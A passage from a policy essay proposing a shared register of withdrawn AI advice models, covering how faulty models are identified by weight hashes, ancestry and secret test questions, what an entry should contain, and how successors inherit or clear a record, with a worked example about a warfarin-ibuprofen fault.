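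Texas has since closed part of the gap. According to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Texas HB 1998*, a reporter had found 49 doctors practising there despite discipline in other states, while the medical board relied on applicants to disclose their own records. The board must now search the Data Bank continuously, and doctors whose licences another state has revoked may not practise in Texas (AHCJ, *‘Dr. Death’ reform law shows the importance of investigating state licensing boards*, 2023). These rules would have helped only a little with Duntsch. The board would have received the McKinney report in January 2013, but it already had complaints about him, and the two hospitals that knew most had reported nothing to the Data Bank.

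### Five ways for a fault to come back

An AI adviser can return through more routes than a person can, partly because many companies can run the same model at once.

| Route | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another brand | A pharmacy chain offers the faulty version under its own name | The weights are identical |
| Fine-tuned copy | A start-up trains the faulty version further on conversations about fitness | The start-up discloses where the model came from, or the copy fails the same tests |
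| Successor with the same fault | The provider trains its next version on the same bad examples | The successor fails the same tests |
| Older version behind other apps | The provider has updated its own app, but other companies' software still sends questions to the old version | The provider's logs show which version answers |
| Downloaded weights | Somebody runs the model on a private computer | Often nothing, unless they offer it to the public |

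The provider can close the fourth route on its own, and should do so as part of every withdrawal. Closing the others requires someone to recognise the model or its fault in another company's product.

### What identifies a model

The weights identify a model better than its name does. Anyone who has the weights file can calculate its hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. The hash reveals nothing useful about how the model works, so a provider can publish it without giving away a trade secret.

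Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on cheaper computers therefore changes its hash, even if the new version gives the same advice about warfarin. Conversely, two products with identical weights have the same hash but may answer differently because one has standing instructions to refuse all questions about medicines.

The register should therefore also record the models that the withdrawn one was built from and a set of questions that the faulty version gets wrong. The faulty version approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin in 78 of 100 runs. A new product that approves it in 70 has the same fault. This doesn't prove that the product is a copy, since unrelated models can make the same mistake, but the danger to the patient is the same.

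### What an entry should contain

Bressman and his colleagues proposed a public database of disciplined models, but a list of product names would not cover most of the routes in the table. Suppose the provider of the health-advice model rolls back the faulty update on 15 June and files this entry the same day.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Health-advice model, update of 2 June, with the hash of its weights | Everyone |
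| Products | The provider's own app and 12 apps from other companies | Everyone |
| Ancestors | The version before the update, and the training data added since | Register staff and auditors |
| Setup | Standing instructions and search tools | Register staff and auditors |
| Fault | Overlooks users' medication lists; approves ibuprofen for people on warfarin | Everyone |
| Evidence | 78 dangerous answers in 100 runs; one confirmed stomach bleed | Everyone |
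| Exposure | About 1,100,000 answers a month | Everyone |
| Test questions | 20 examples and 200 secret questions | Everyone sees the examples; only register staff and auditors see the rest |
| Reason for withdrawal | Unsafe advice | Everyone |
| Status | Withdrawn from all medical advice | Everyone |

Most of the questions stay secret, like most of the NOHARM test cases, so that developers can't train a model on them. Providers should have to state why they withdrew a model, so that they can't describe a dangerous model's withdrawal as a routine replacement, as Baylor did with Duntsch's departure in its letter. Exposure figures let readers compare providers of different sizes.

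A company may reasonably object to publishing every app's supplier, because competitors would learn whose model it uses. But the register should still name apps that ran a faulty version, because their users need to know whether they received the bad advice. Training data and standing instructions are more sensitive and less useful to the public, so only register staff and auditors should see them.

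### Who must consult the register

Deployers should have to search the register before they adopt a model and then receive automatic alerts about it, because a single check would miss faults discovered later. Companies that host models for others should have the same duty. The Texas law is a good precedent, since it requires a continuous search for every licensed doctor and prompt updates to public profiles, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023).

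If a deployer checks the register and finds an open entry for a dangerous fault, it should be barred from using the model for that kind of advice until somebody shows that the fault is gone. The medical, legal and financial regulators should share one register, because a model that overlooks a patient's medicines may also overlook a client's debts. With separate registers, a model withdrawn from one field could move into another, as brokers move into insurance.

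### When a successor inherits the record

A provider could clear a model's record by changing one weight if no successor inherited its entries. But requiring every successor to inherit them permanently would give providers a reason to hide where their models came from, or to abandon a good model that needed only a small correction.

A reasonable compromise is for an entry to carry over to any model that is derived from the faulty weights, uses the training data suspected of causing the fault, or fails the entry's test questions. The provider could then clear the successor by showing about 3,000 varied answers without a serious error, the same evidence suggested earlier for lifting a blocked topic, as long as an outside auditor repeats the test. A model trained from scratch on different data would start without an entry if it passed the test questions, but the provider's own history would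 remain visible.

### Correcting and closing entries

A wrong entry in the register can drive away a company's customers. A competitor might report a fault that doesn't exist, or a user might confuse two apps with similar names. Register staff should therefore reproduce every fault before they publish it. During the check, the model's deployers should see a provisional notice, because complete secrecy let Duntsch keep a clean record while he was injuring people.

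FINRA's grounds for deletion would work well here if applied strictly. Staff should delete an entry only if the model could not have given the reported answer, the report was clearly false or the model was not involved. An outside expert should argue for keeping the entry, so that the decision-maker doesn't hear only the provider's account. If the fault was real and the provider has corrected it, staff should mark the entry as closed but leave it visible, so that an investigator who finds the same fault two years later knows it has happened before.

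### One withdrawal, followed through the register

The provider's rollback on 15 June changes only its own app. The 12 other apps still send about 100,000 questions a month to the faulty version, which would cause about 100 extra seriously harmful answers a month. The register alerts all 12 companies, and the provider switches off the faulty version for them the next day.

In July a start-up offers a hospital a "medication coach". The hospital searches for the hash of the coach's weights and finds nothing, because the start-up has fine-tuned the model. But the start-up has to declare the model's ancestors, and it names the June update. Register staff run the 200 secret questions through the coach, which gives dangerous answers to 60 of them. The hospital can't use it for advice on medicines until the start-up corrects the fault. If the start-up had lied about the ancestors, the same test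 would have revealed the problem, and the false declaration would be grounds for a penalty.

A month later, a rival reports that an unrelated health app has the fault too. Staff run the same questions and find no dangerous answers, so they don't publish an entry, and the provisional notice disappears within a day.

In September the provider releases a successor that it trained partly on the data from the June update. The successor inherits the entry, then gives 3,000 varied answers about drug interactions without a serious error, first in the provider's tests and then in the auditor's. Staff clear the successor, but the June update stays withdrawn.

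### Open weights

A register cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. It can help hospitals and companies avoid a faulty version, and websites that distribute the weights can remove the file or add a warning. But someone who runs a private copy may never check the register, and someone who fine-tunes the model and offers it from abroad may ignore it. A regulator can act against a public service that it finds, as Pennsylvania did with Character.AI, but not against thousands of copies on private computers.

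Publishing the weights also has safety advantages. Researchers can calculate the hash themselves, rerun the test questions without the provider's permission and study the fault after the provider has withdrawn its own service. A hospital with enough expertise can correct its copy without waiting for the provider.

These advantages don't replace the power to withdraw a model, so a provider that plans to publish the weights of a model likely to give medical, legal or financial advice should test it more thoroughly first. It could offer the model through its own service for a few months and publish the weights only after expert reviewers have checked a large sample of real answers.
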